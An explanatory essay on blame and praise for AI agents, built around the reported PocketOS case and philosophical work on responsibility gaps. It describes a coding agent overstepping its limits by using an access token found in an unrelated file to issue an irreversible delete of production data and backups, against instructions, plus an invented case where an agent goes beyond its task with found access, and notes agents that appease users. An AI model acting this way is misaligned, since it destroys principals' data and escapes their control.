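# Blame and praise when AI agents act on people's behalf

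## Delegating to an AI agent, and what blame and praise require

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out steps towards it. It can search files, run code, use login details and send commands to outside services, whereas a chatbot only answers. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is its principal. An agent usually involves several parties: the user gives it the task, the deployer offers it as a service or puts it to work, and the developer built the underlying model. None of them picks the individual steps, and sometimes none of them could have. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about who deserves blame when an agent does harm and who deserves praise when it does good, and some hold that in certain cases nobody does.

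There are now many real incidents to inform the dispute. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Some were actual losses, and others were demonstrations by researchers that a loss was possible. Its introduction attributes such failures to a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, access to tools and delegated authority.

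### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it hit a mismatched credential. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a string of characters that authorises one program to command another, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The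 volume held both the live data and its backups, and all of it was deleted in nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars.

Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reported in the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the recovery took thirty minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper.

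Each party had contributed to what happened. Crane had created the token, for managing web domains, and had left it where the agent could read it. His company also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In his defence, Crane says that nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens showed how much this one could do, and that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway disputed the last point. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that a customer could have chosen, including one tied to a single project. But Abdelwahab also concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. A fairly careful customer could therefore have missed the safer option.

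Railway also contributed through the design of its delete command. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and final. People could lose data this way without using an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer antjanlaban (2026) had already reported using the same command to delete the wrong production volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee had replied that the grace period covered only the dashboard. Railway extended it to the programming interface after the PocketOS deletion.

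By Crane's account, Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying production systems. On the day, the only safeguard was a written instruction. According to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), someone had reportedly told the agent not to touch production, but no technical control enforced the instruction. Anthropic supplied the model that selected the deletion as a sensible next step. Crane framed the event as a failure by Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's share of the blame for a later post.

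Many people online disagreed with Crane. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes what he identifies as the most viral reply, which called the disaster "100% this guy's fault". Boran largely agrees, but grants that Railway's backups were badly designed and that Cursor had overstepped before. Marcus, in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, considers it half right to blame the user. He argues that Crane should have kept separate backups, but that the industry had encouraged inexperienced people to rely on tools that do not reliably follow their own rules. In the Hacker News thread for jeremyccrane's *An AI agent deleted our production database*, one commenter said the agent could no more be blamed than a tractor that ploughs up a groundhog's den.

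Similar incidents have drawn quite different judgments, even from the people involved. After a coding agent erased his live site, the software developer Alexey Grigorev told readers that he had "over-relied" on the agent (Fortune, 2026). After an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production data in 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

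### A mirror case

In an invented variant of this case, the same company gives the same agent the same loose instruction, and the same token lies in the same unrelated file. While looking into the credential problem, the agent discovers that a clean-up job due to run that night will wipe the production volume, including the backups. Nobody else knows about the fault. The agent uses the token to correct the job, then returns to its task. The founder reads about it in the log the next morning. Without the correction, he would have lost his business.

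This invented founder did no more than Crane did. He also left the token unsecured, and his safeguards were no better. If Crane deserves some blame for the deletion, does the founder deserve some praise for the rescue? Most people will probably hesitate. To explain why, we need some account of what blame and praise require.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the usual account is that a person is open to praise or blame for an action only if she meets two conditions, and meeting both is enough. The control condition is that she had enough influence over what happened, which on one standard reading means that she could have done otherwise. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition is that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. Some philosophers understandably treat knowledge as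 part of control, since nobody can avoid an outcome she has no way of foreseeing. Keeping the two conditions separate is more useful here because they fail in different places.

Merely causing an outcome doesn't satisfy either condition. The agent's command caused the deletion the way lightning causes a fire, and the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this kind of causal responsibility from moral responsibility.

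Crane had no useful control during the nine seconds. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes him watching the agent in real time, unable to do anything. He had a good deal of control beforehand, when he could have chosen a token with narrower permissions, kept it elsewhere or stored a backup with another company. Cursor could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed it. Every human party's control lay in these earlier decisions, so blame depends more on what each of them knew or should have known at the time.

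Crane falsely believed that his token could only manage domains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the common analysis of ignorance as the lack of a true belief. Ignorance does not always excuse, because a person who fails to take the care a reasonable person would have taken is negligent, and can be blamed for a result she did not foresee. Crane may have been negligent in not checking the token. His post lists earlier episodes in which Cursor agents overrode explicit instructions, and his excuse is much weaker if he knew of them before April than if he collected them afterwards.

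Whether a careless decision causes harm can depend on luck. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had switched off approval prompts on their coding agents, in an environment that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so the organisation recorded no incident. The exposure was much like that at PocketOS. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, denies that consequences, even foreseen ones, add to the blame a person deserves for deciding to act wrongly. If he is right, and if leaving such access open was wrong, those developers deserve as much blame as Crane does for an equal lapse. So does the founder in the mirror case,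 whose carelessness ended in a rescue. Anyone who finds that too harsh has to explain how a result outside a person's control can change what the person deserves.

### What praise seems to need besides

The literature on responsibility concentrates on blame, but ordinary judgement sets different conditions for praise. Suppose a man hands in a lost wallet because he has noticed the security camera. He has control and knows what he is doing, but he earns little praise. We also look for effort, skill, sacrifice or a good motive, though not necessarily all of them. A surgeon can deserve praise for skill even when an operation takes little effort, and a clumsy volunteer can deserve it for trying.

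The PocketOS case is a small real example. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) commends Railway for turning a disaster into a scare, because Cooper responded that same weekend and his team restored the data from disaster backups on different storage. Someone at Railway had foreseen such a failure and prepared for it, and praise for that preparation is compatible with blame for the delete command.

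The founder in the mirror case has a much weaker claim to praise. He did not know of the fault or look for it, and he gave up nothing to have it repaired. He did choose a capable agent, which may earn him a little credit. The larger problem is that carelessness can make a person blameworthy for a harm she should have foreseen but didn't, while failing to think about a benefit never makes her praiseworthy for it. This is one reason to suspect that a user could still be to blame for an agent's failures but lose the credit for its successes.

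Engineers at Cursor and Anthropic look like better candidates for praise, since they put skill and effort into building something that finds faults. But the agent saved the data in the mirror case because it was ready to go beyond its task with whatever access it found, and the same trait led it to destroy the data in the real case. It would be odd to praise the engineers for that trait in the mirror case and ignore it when judging them in the real one.

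### Deserving blame, having to answer, having to pay

Arguments like the one over PocketOS confuse blameworthiness, answerability and liability. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame, whether or not anyone blames them. A person is answerable if others can rightly ask them to explain what happened and respond to it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong.

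Crane was answerable to the rental firms whether or not he was at fault, because they had bought a service from him and had no dealings with Cursor or Railway. He spent the Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Someone who thinks he was blameless can still think he owed them this help. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on contracts and statutes, and Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

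Praise has rough counterparts. The hypothetical founder keeps the rescued data and the income it brings, and nobody would take these away just because he had not earned praise. But if a customer asked how the company had avoided the loss, he could only read out the log.

### A human delegate and a software one

Suppose the delegate had been a junior engineer. She runs into the credential problem, finds a master key in someone else's file and deletes the volume on a guess. Crane could then blame her directly, because she understood the rule and could have asked. She can also explain herself, feel the force of the complaint and behave differently next week. Her manager would still be to blame for leaving the key in the file, since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. If she had instead found and repaired the fatal clean-up job, most of the praise would go to her, and some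 to the manager who trained her and trusted her with the work.

Agency law has settled rules for delegation. As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises them, a human agent's authorised acts bind the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty in return. The paper discusses the work of the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who finds that these rules fit AI agents badly because it is hard to establish what the system knows or ought to know, and how far its authority extends.

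If software replaces the engineer, the manager's share of the blame stays the same, but the engineer's share is hard to assign. When asked why it had deleted the data, the PocketOS agent generated a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that studies have found agents inclined to appease the user. An apology in reply to an angry question is therefore poor evidence of understanding or remorse. By contrast, antjanlaban, who wrote to Railway about having deleted the wrong volume, was a person who would have to live with the result.

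Responsibility was easier to assign with older machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people hold the operator responsible for what a machine does, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. An AI agent has no specification for the steps it will take, because people use agents to avoid having to write those steps down. The engineer's share of responsibility might then pass to the user or to the companies behind the agent, or it might disappear. A few philosophers would assign it to the agent itself.

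### Three problems that share a name

Writers on AI use responsibility "gaps" to refer to at least three different problems, including blame gaps and praise gaps. In a blame gap, a harm occurs that would normally call for blame, but no one is blameworthy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had this problem in mind when, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts, he coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers do not control. In a praise gap, a good outcome occurs that would normally call for praise, but no one is praiseworthy.

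An identification problem differs from a blame gap because someone does deserve the blame or praise, but nobody can work out who. The problem grows with the number of agents and companies involved. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that in a system of many agents the chain of responsibility may have no unique end. Better records help with part of this, and Leung and colleagues want companies to keep enough records to reconstruct which instructions, credentials and approvals were in force when an agent acted. Records can't close a true blame gap, because nobody is at fault and better records would only make that clearer.

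People can also blame or praise the wrong person. According to the same study of legal responsibilities, people involved in a failure tend to blame others further up the chain rather than acknowledge their own part in it. Outsiders tend to blame whoever was in charge. After the PocketOS failure, Crane blamed his suppliers, while outsiders blamed him. Marcus quotes a complaint that when AI succeeds, people call it a miracle of the technology, but when it fails, they blame the human who wrote the prompt.

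Identification is the easiest problem in the PocketOS case, because the token, the command and the missing delay are all public knowledge. Some people are probably misplacing blame, at least those who put all of it on one party. It is hard to argue for a complete blame gap when people made so many avoidable decisions, though one could still argue that the agent's own choice to delete leaves some blame that no person's share covers. A praise gap is more plausible in the mirror case, because there are fewer human decisions to praise.

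## The view that some errors leave no one to blame

Responsibility for what a machine does usually lies with whoever has control of it, the operator or the manufacturer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, treats the operating manual as a transfer of control. The manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who uses the device accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an implicit manual, which covers burning but not exploding. Matthias thought that nobody could write such a manual for a machine that learns.

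His argument has five steps:

1. The maker of a learning machine does not fix its behaviour, which depends partly on what the machine picks up from its surroundings.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
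4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So some of the harm that learning machines do has no responsible person behind it.

Matthias largely takes the fourth step for granted and concentrates on the first two. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer built the lift properly, and may even be able to prove that waiting times will reach a minimum in the long run. But the lift learns by trial and error while people are using it, so its makers have to permit some mistakes. Otherwise it could not adapt when a week-long conference fills one floor.

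Matthias thinks closer supervision would not help much. Some machines have better information than their operators, and others act too fast for anyone to step in. If a human expert could check every decision, nobody would need the machine. He also doubts that society will give up such machines.

The first step needs some adjustment for today's AI agents. The model inside an agent usually stays fixed after release, so the agent, unlike the lift, does not learn while in use. Its behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons. Matthias had already noted that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its designers must infer its behaviour from tests. An agent also acts on instructions from many sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists the system prompt, the user's request, text the model itself has generated, and the output of tools and other agents.

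*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, classifies Matthias as a "fatalist", someone who thinks nobody can resolve the gap. That seems too strong. He ends his article by asking for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation, and he later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

A more serious difficulty is that few people would feel any blame was missing in the example Matthias begins with. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control. Visibility is poor, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. It is an accident for which nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. An executive's lateness doesn't normally call for much blame either.

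### Ruling out the candidates one by one

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The bombing would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try in this case.

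The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. Sparrow thinks they are not to blame if they did their work well and warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, because a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them in that case to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

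The commanding officer did take a known risk. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire also takes one, and he is responsible if a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he does not accept it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what such a weapon does without determining it.

The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be as serious as sending a soldier. Armies want robots so that they can avoid risking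 soldiers.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible themselves. He concludes that armies should not use the weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes.

The same argument by elimination applies to civilian agents, with the developer in place of the programmer and the user or deployer in place of the officer. The developer built a general-purpose model and published its known failings. The user asked for a result and did not choose the steps. The agent is no easier to punish than the aircraft. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. But nobody has complete control over a dog, an employee or a car on an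 icy road either, and the control condition requires only sufficient control.

Sparrow also assumes that, to the extent that an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The junior engineer from the previous section is a problem for this assumption. She is as autonomous as anyone, yet her manager shares the blame if he left the master key where she could find it. Sparrow could reply that the manager is to blame for leaving the key out, but not for the deletion. That would preserve a gap in responsibility, but a smaller one, because a human would still bear a good deal of blame for making the deletion possible.

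### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher pointed out that victims could be compensated through a public insurance fund or through strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. Punishment is harder to arrange than compensation because, on the retributive view, people should be punished only if they deserve it.

Danaher argues that most people are retributivists by inclination. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people matched punishment to the wrong done and to the offender's blameworthiness, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more work, and victims to look for someone to blame. But robots lack the mental states that culpability requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. People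 will then want to punish someone when no one is an appropriate target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

For someone to be a fit target for retribution, he requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so a retribution gap can exist where there is no blame gap. Crane, for example, could deserve blame for failing to check his token without deserving punishment.

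A strict retributivist might question whether there is a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher concedes the point. The gap he describes arises because people want someone punished when nobody deserves it. He worries that, in their frustration, they may pick a scapegoat or lose respect for courts that never seem to convict anyone.

One proposed remedy is for senior managers to accept in advance that they answer for their company's robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. To show how this can go wrong, Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing about the crimes. Under a rule that strict, there is always someone to punish, but that person may not deserve it.

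### Many hands

The problem gets worse when many people contribute. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and Danaher observes that no single member controls the finished product, so at best many people each bear a little blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. With AI agents, the contributors may never have met. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that the maker may be a loose software collective in which no programmer knows much about the field where the agent ends up working. The paper warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

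However, involving more people does not by itself reduce each person's blame. If ten people each walk past an open gate, each is as much to blame as one person would have been alone. Involving many people creates a responsibility gap only when dividing the work reduces what each person can control or know. Otherwise, it mostly makes it harder to find out who did what.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a group makes the decision. Suppose three managers agree to give an agent access to production data only if it is both useful and safe, and they vote on the two points separately. One thinks it useful but unsafe, another thinks it safe but useless, and the third thinks it both. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the agent gets access that two of the three would have refused. Theorists call this kind of case a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes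 Braham and van Hees's proof that, in such cases, any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among the participants must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. A company that always wants one clearly responsible person may have to let that person decide alone.

### Gaps in blame, in answers and in duty

Matthias used "responsibility" broadly, and later writers have split his gap into several. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) reviews two of these classifications. In the first, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish a gap in culpability, which is the blame gap, from gaps in moral and public accountability, where nobody can properly explain to the people affected or to the public what happened. They add a gap in active responsibility, where nobody takes on the job of preventing future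 harm. The second, from a European Commission report on driverless vehicles, lists five gaps, including the lack of a duty to pay compensation. It also distinguishes the lack of a duty to prevent harm from the lack of a disposition to take responsibility.

A person can accept some of these gaps and reject others. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a gap in culpability. He thinks Matthias demands full and direct control when partial, indirect control is enough for blame. He says no one is to blame for the harm in the remaining cases, as when an attentive driver within the speed limit hits a pedestrian who has run into the road.

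But Khomkhunsorn does believe in the other two gaps, which he explains mostly in psychological terms. People who rely heavily on automation stop experiencing its results as their own. They then feel no need to explain those results, and they lose sight of what their role requires of them. So a user could be fully to blame for what an agent did and sincerely feel that it had nothing to do with her, and proving that she was to blame would not change that feeling.

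Danaher's review also mentions Sven Nyholm, who distinguishes gaps in praise from gaps in blame. Matthias's argument supports both equally. He counts gratitude and praise among the attitudes that a responsible person can deserve, and none of his first four steps depends on the outcome being bad. If nobody controlled or foresaw what the agent did, then nobody earned praise for the rescue in the mirror case either. People may find a gap in praise easier to accept because a rescue leaves no victim with a grievance.

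Whether a gap exists may also depend on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, contrast two views. On the first, control and knowledge determine whether a person is responsible, and we try to judge this correctly when we blame people. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, our practices of blaming determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and also believed in a gap. This is unsurprising, because if a society began to blame deployers for whatever their agents did, and the blame seemed fitting, a follower of Strawson could say that deployers had become responsible. Someone who holds the first view could still say that deployers were being blamed without being responsible.

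### Gaps worth having

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that a gap would be bad, but Danaher came to disagree, at least about tragic choices. In a tragic choice, a person has two obligations, can meet only one, and wrongs someone either way. A doctor faces such a choice when she has two dying patients and time to save only one. She may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her. She could hand the decision to someone else, but that only moves the burden, much as Facebook moved the distress of viewing terrible images onto its content moderators.

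A machine can make the choice without distress, but this spares the doctor only if nobody traces the choice back to her. Danaher therefore concludes that we should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. He limits this to reliable systems and truly tragic choices, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) gave a different reason to welcome responsibility gaps. They argued that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, which is some reason to let machines decide where the risk of wrongdoing is high, though other considerations can outweigh it. A victim may not find this persuasive, since her injury is just as bad and now nobody owes her an apology. Gogoshin (2024) takes a more radical view in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubting that our practices of blame are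 worth protecting.

Critics reply that delegating is itself a choice. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when every way of resolving the dilemma would wrong someone. He adds that nobody should blame the managers for a tragic choice anyway. His answer is fair, but it covers only tragic choices.

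Abuse is a bigger problem for Danaher's position. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when people obscure their responsibility by letting a technology act and then using it to fend off demands for an explanation. In one of their examples, which Danaher discusses, Facebook's automated system had facilitated antisemitic advertisements. The company pointed to the system's complexity, although it controlled how the system was used and made money from the advertising. Any organisation that benefits from a gap has a motive to describe its choices as tragic. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes open deliberation, before anyone delegates, about whether the choice really is tragic. But someone has to make sure this deliberation happens and would be to blame if it didn't, so even a gap worth having depends on people who can be held responsible.

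### Foreseeing an error or a kind of error

Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps would not apply to the PocketOS deletion, because it was not a tragic choice. A follower of Matthias could still say that neither Crane nor any of the companies chose the deletion or could have predicted it. Nobody would then be to blame for the deletion itself, even if some of them deserve blame for the token, the backups and the delete command.

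This verdict, like the rest of the argument, depends on the premise that a person must be able to foresee a particular error to be responsible for it, and not just know how often such errors happen. Matthias defends this premise only in a footnote. He writes that we may know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, but this does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so he thinks it does not help us decide who is responsible.

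Sparrow's example of an artillery officer suggests otherwise. The officer knows that some shells will go astray but not which ones, and Sparrow still holds him responsible for the deaths. Matthias would need to explain why the same kind of knowledge does not make someone responsible when they give an agent access to a live database. Sparrow would answer that an agent, unlike a shell, makes choices, but it is unclear why that should excuse a person who knew the agent might choose badly. If foreseeing the kind of error is enough for blame, then anyone who should have guarded against it was negligent, and the only errors with no one to blame are those of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

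## The view that the people behind the system are to blame

A person can be to blame for harm she neither intended nor expected. A lorry driver who never checks his brakes does not mean to hit anyone and may never have thought that he could. He is still negligent, because he did not take the care that a reasonable driver takes. Many philosophers think that negligence, together with the worse faults of recklessness and malice, covers most cases in which anyone would want to blame someone for what an AI system did.

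Königs (2022) makes the point with an invented engineer in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. She builds an autonomous vehicle by herself, so she has no colleagues to share the blame. Once the vehicle sets off, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures bystanders. This is the lack of control and foresight that Matthias described, yet she is plainly to blame, because she should have done more to anticipate and limit the risk. If she had known that the risk was high and sent the vehicle out anyway, she would have been reckless, which is worse.

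The philosopher Matt King has doubted whether negligence deserves blame. Unlike a reckless person, who ignores a known risk, a negligent person is unaware of the risk, and King doubts that anyone can be blameworthy for lacking a mental state. Königs answers that if King is right, negligence is never blameworthy, with or without AI. The lorry driver would then be blameless too, so the absence of blame would not be due to the machine's autonomy.

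Courts in the United Kingdom already use a version of this standard. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her harm and loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* finds the test hard to apply to users of AI agents, because the harm must also have been foreseeable. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send some text, so she might be responsible if the text is defamatory. She may not foresee a more unusual action. But the paper expects negligence to cover more cases as the risks become common knowledge. If agents became known for inserting security flaws into code, a user who never checked the code would have a poor excuse. How much checking is reasonable depends on the size of the risk and the burden of avoiding it.

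### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time at a junction, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. This reasoning, which philosophers call tracing, follows the harm back to a moment when the person had control and knew or should have known where his choice might lead. When an AI agent causes harm, that moment could be when a user granted it access to a database, a deployer turned off the approval prompts, or a developer released a model with a known fault.

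Tracing keeps the knowledge condition but applies it at an earlier time. If someone had secretly put vodka in the driver's orange juice, his decision to drink it would not make him blameworthy. Similarly, a user who gives an agent access to a harmless folder is not to blame if a colleague later fills the folder with passwords and tells nobody.

Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon, he argues that a commander may have no control over a particular harm but still controls the risk of it by deciding whether to use the weapon. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, describe this as the most obvious reply to Matthias: the people who deployed the system knew that it was "predictably unpredictable" and could have used something else. The usual answer is that we would lose a great deal by refusing to use such systems, especially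 as they become safer overall. That may well justify deploying them, but it doesn't excuse deploying them carelessly.

A 2026 article from the Association for Computing Machinery, republished by AIhub, applies the same reasoning to agents. It calls "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation", one that seems to account for a failure and so stops people from asking who was responsible. If a machine deletes a live system, the article argues, one person set the machine's permissions, another designed its training, and another approved its deployment. Wasserziehr similarly warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more we humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

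An investigator can use the list of human choices to decide where to look, but the list does not show that any of those choices was faulty. People design the training of every model, including models whose makers took every reasonable precaution.

In the PocketOS case, she would find several lapses, including the unchecked token and the instant delete command. Crane, Cursor and Railway could each have corrected their lapses without predicting what the agent would do on 24 April.

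### Who sets the goal and who can stop the machine

Sparrow's argument assumes that the machine acts independently. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants that machines are fairly sophisticated agents but denies that they act independently. A self-driving car pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But it does not choose its destination, it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did, and a human can take over from it or change its software.

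Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, the two of them are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. He thinks the car likewise acts together with people, because they set its goal and supervise it.

He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would blame the adult, however little of the work he did. This is also a good answer to Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, since we blame the people who arm children and send them to fight.

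Nyholm adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse. If a person chooses to use a machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that she cannot control it, she is responsible for the harm it does. A responsibility gap would arise only if the machine were an independent agent in some stronger sense, and he argues that cars and military robots are not.

Nyholm finds it difficult to decide which human is most responsible. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man inside the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm proposes asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and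 professional roles matter too. He does not say how to weigh the answers when they point to different people. This can happen when a car's owner chooses the destination and its manufacturer determines how it drives, and the same division is normal with AI agents.

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replied that this is why worries about gaps are still justified. Several people may be involved without working together on anything. But that mostly creates an identification problem, not a blame gap.

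Nyholm concedes that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of machines and could not stop them. His argument is therefore strongest for an agent whose user is watching and can interrupt it. It is weaker for an agent that runs overnight unsupervised, although a person still gave it the task and decided to leave it alone.

### The start button

Calderonio's argument in *The Start Button Problem* (2025) does not depend on anyone watching. He imagines a fully automated car factory where a human only presses a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute out of other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio holds that the robots did not decide anything and only executed a program that had allowed for such adaptations from the beginning.

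He contrasts this with ordinary delegation. When an employee accepts a task from her manager, she takes on responsibility for it along with the power to carry it out. If the manager forces her to do it, she does not take on the responsibility. A program cannot accept or refuse, so starting one is a one-sided act that transfers no responsibility. People also respond to triggers, such as an alarm clock, but Calderonio argues that a person who hears the alarm can choose to stay in bed.

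He concludes that the decision to press the button is the "last relevant will" behind any harm that follows. Nothing would have happened without that decision, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can at least foresee that the weapon may make mistakes.

The first reason is weak, because the factory would not have run without its electrician either, and nobody would blame him for the altered car. Foreseeability is a much better reason, but it is already why we blame people for ordinary negligence. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for unexpected behaviour, and he claims only to narrow the gap.

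It is also unclear whose will matters. Calderonio says that when a program refuses an instruction, the refusal expresses the programmer's will. By the same reasoning, the robots' substitute part expressed the programmer's will, which would make the programmer at least as good a candidate for blame as whoever pressed the button.

His point about delegation is more useful. A manager who gives a job to a competent engineer can often stop worrying about the details, because the engineer has taken responsibility for them. A user who gives the same job to a program cannot say that anyone has done this, so the duty to guard against mistakes stays with the people.

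### What exactly would be missing

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any special gap in responsibility. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument as follows. There is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

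Tigard has a point in the second half, even though it looks like a trick because a case with no fitting target is what Matthias meant by a gap. Nobody feels that a culprit is missing after a pure accident like the fall of Matthias's Mars vehicle. Sparrow would say that bombing soldiers who have surrendered is different, since it obviously calls for blame. Tigard could answer that it calls for blame when a person does it, but that we should not expect a culprit if no person did it and nobody was careless.

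In Tigard's own account, responsibility is a flexible practice. Owners already answer for their dogs' bites, although the dogs are not responsible and the owners did not predict the bites. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he observes that when someone cannot understand our demands or respond to them in the usual way, we adjust how we deal with them. He thinks we can adjust to machines too, for instance by demanding that they do better in future.

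Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this. They point out that people often lack knowledge and control of their own actions. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and hidden biases affect our decisions without our noticing, though some of these findings are disputed. If every lack of knowledge or control removed responsibility, people would hardly be responsible for anything. But Vallor and Vierkant think Tigard is too optimistic. Blame improves people's behaviour when they are vulnerable to the reactions of those they have hurt. The staff of a large AI company may never encounter those people, and the software has no feelings to appeal to.

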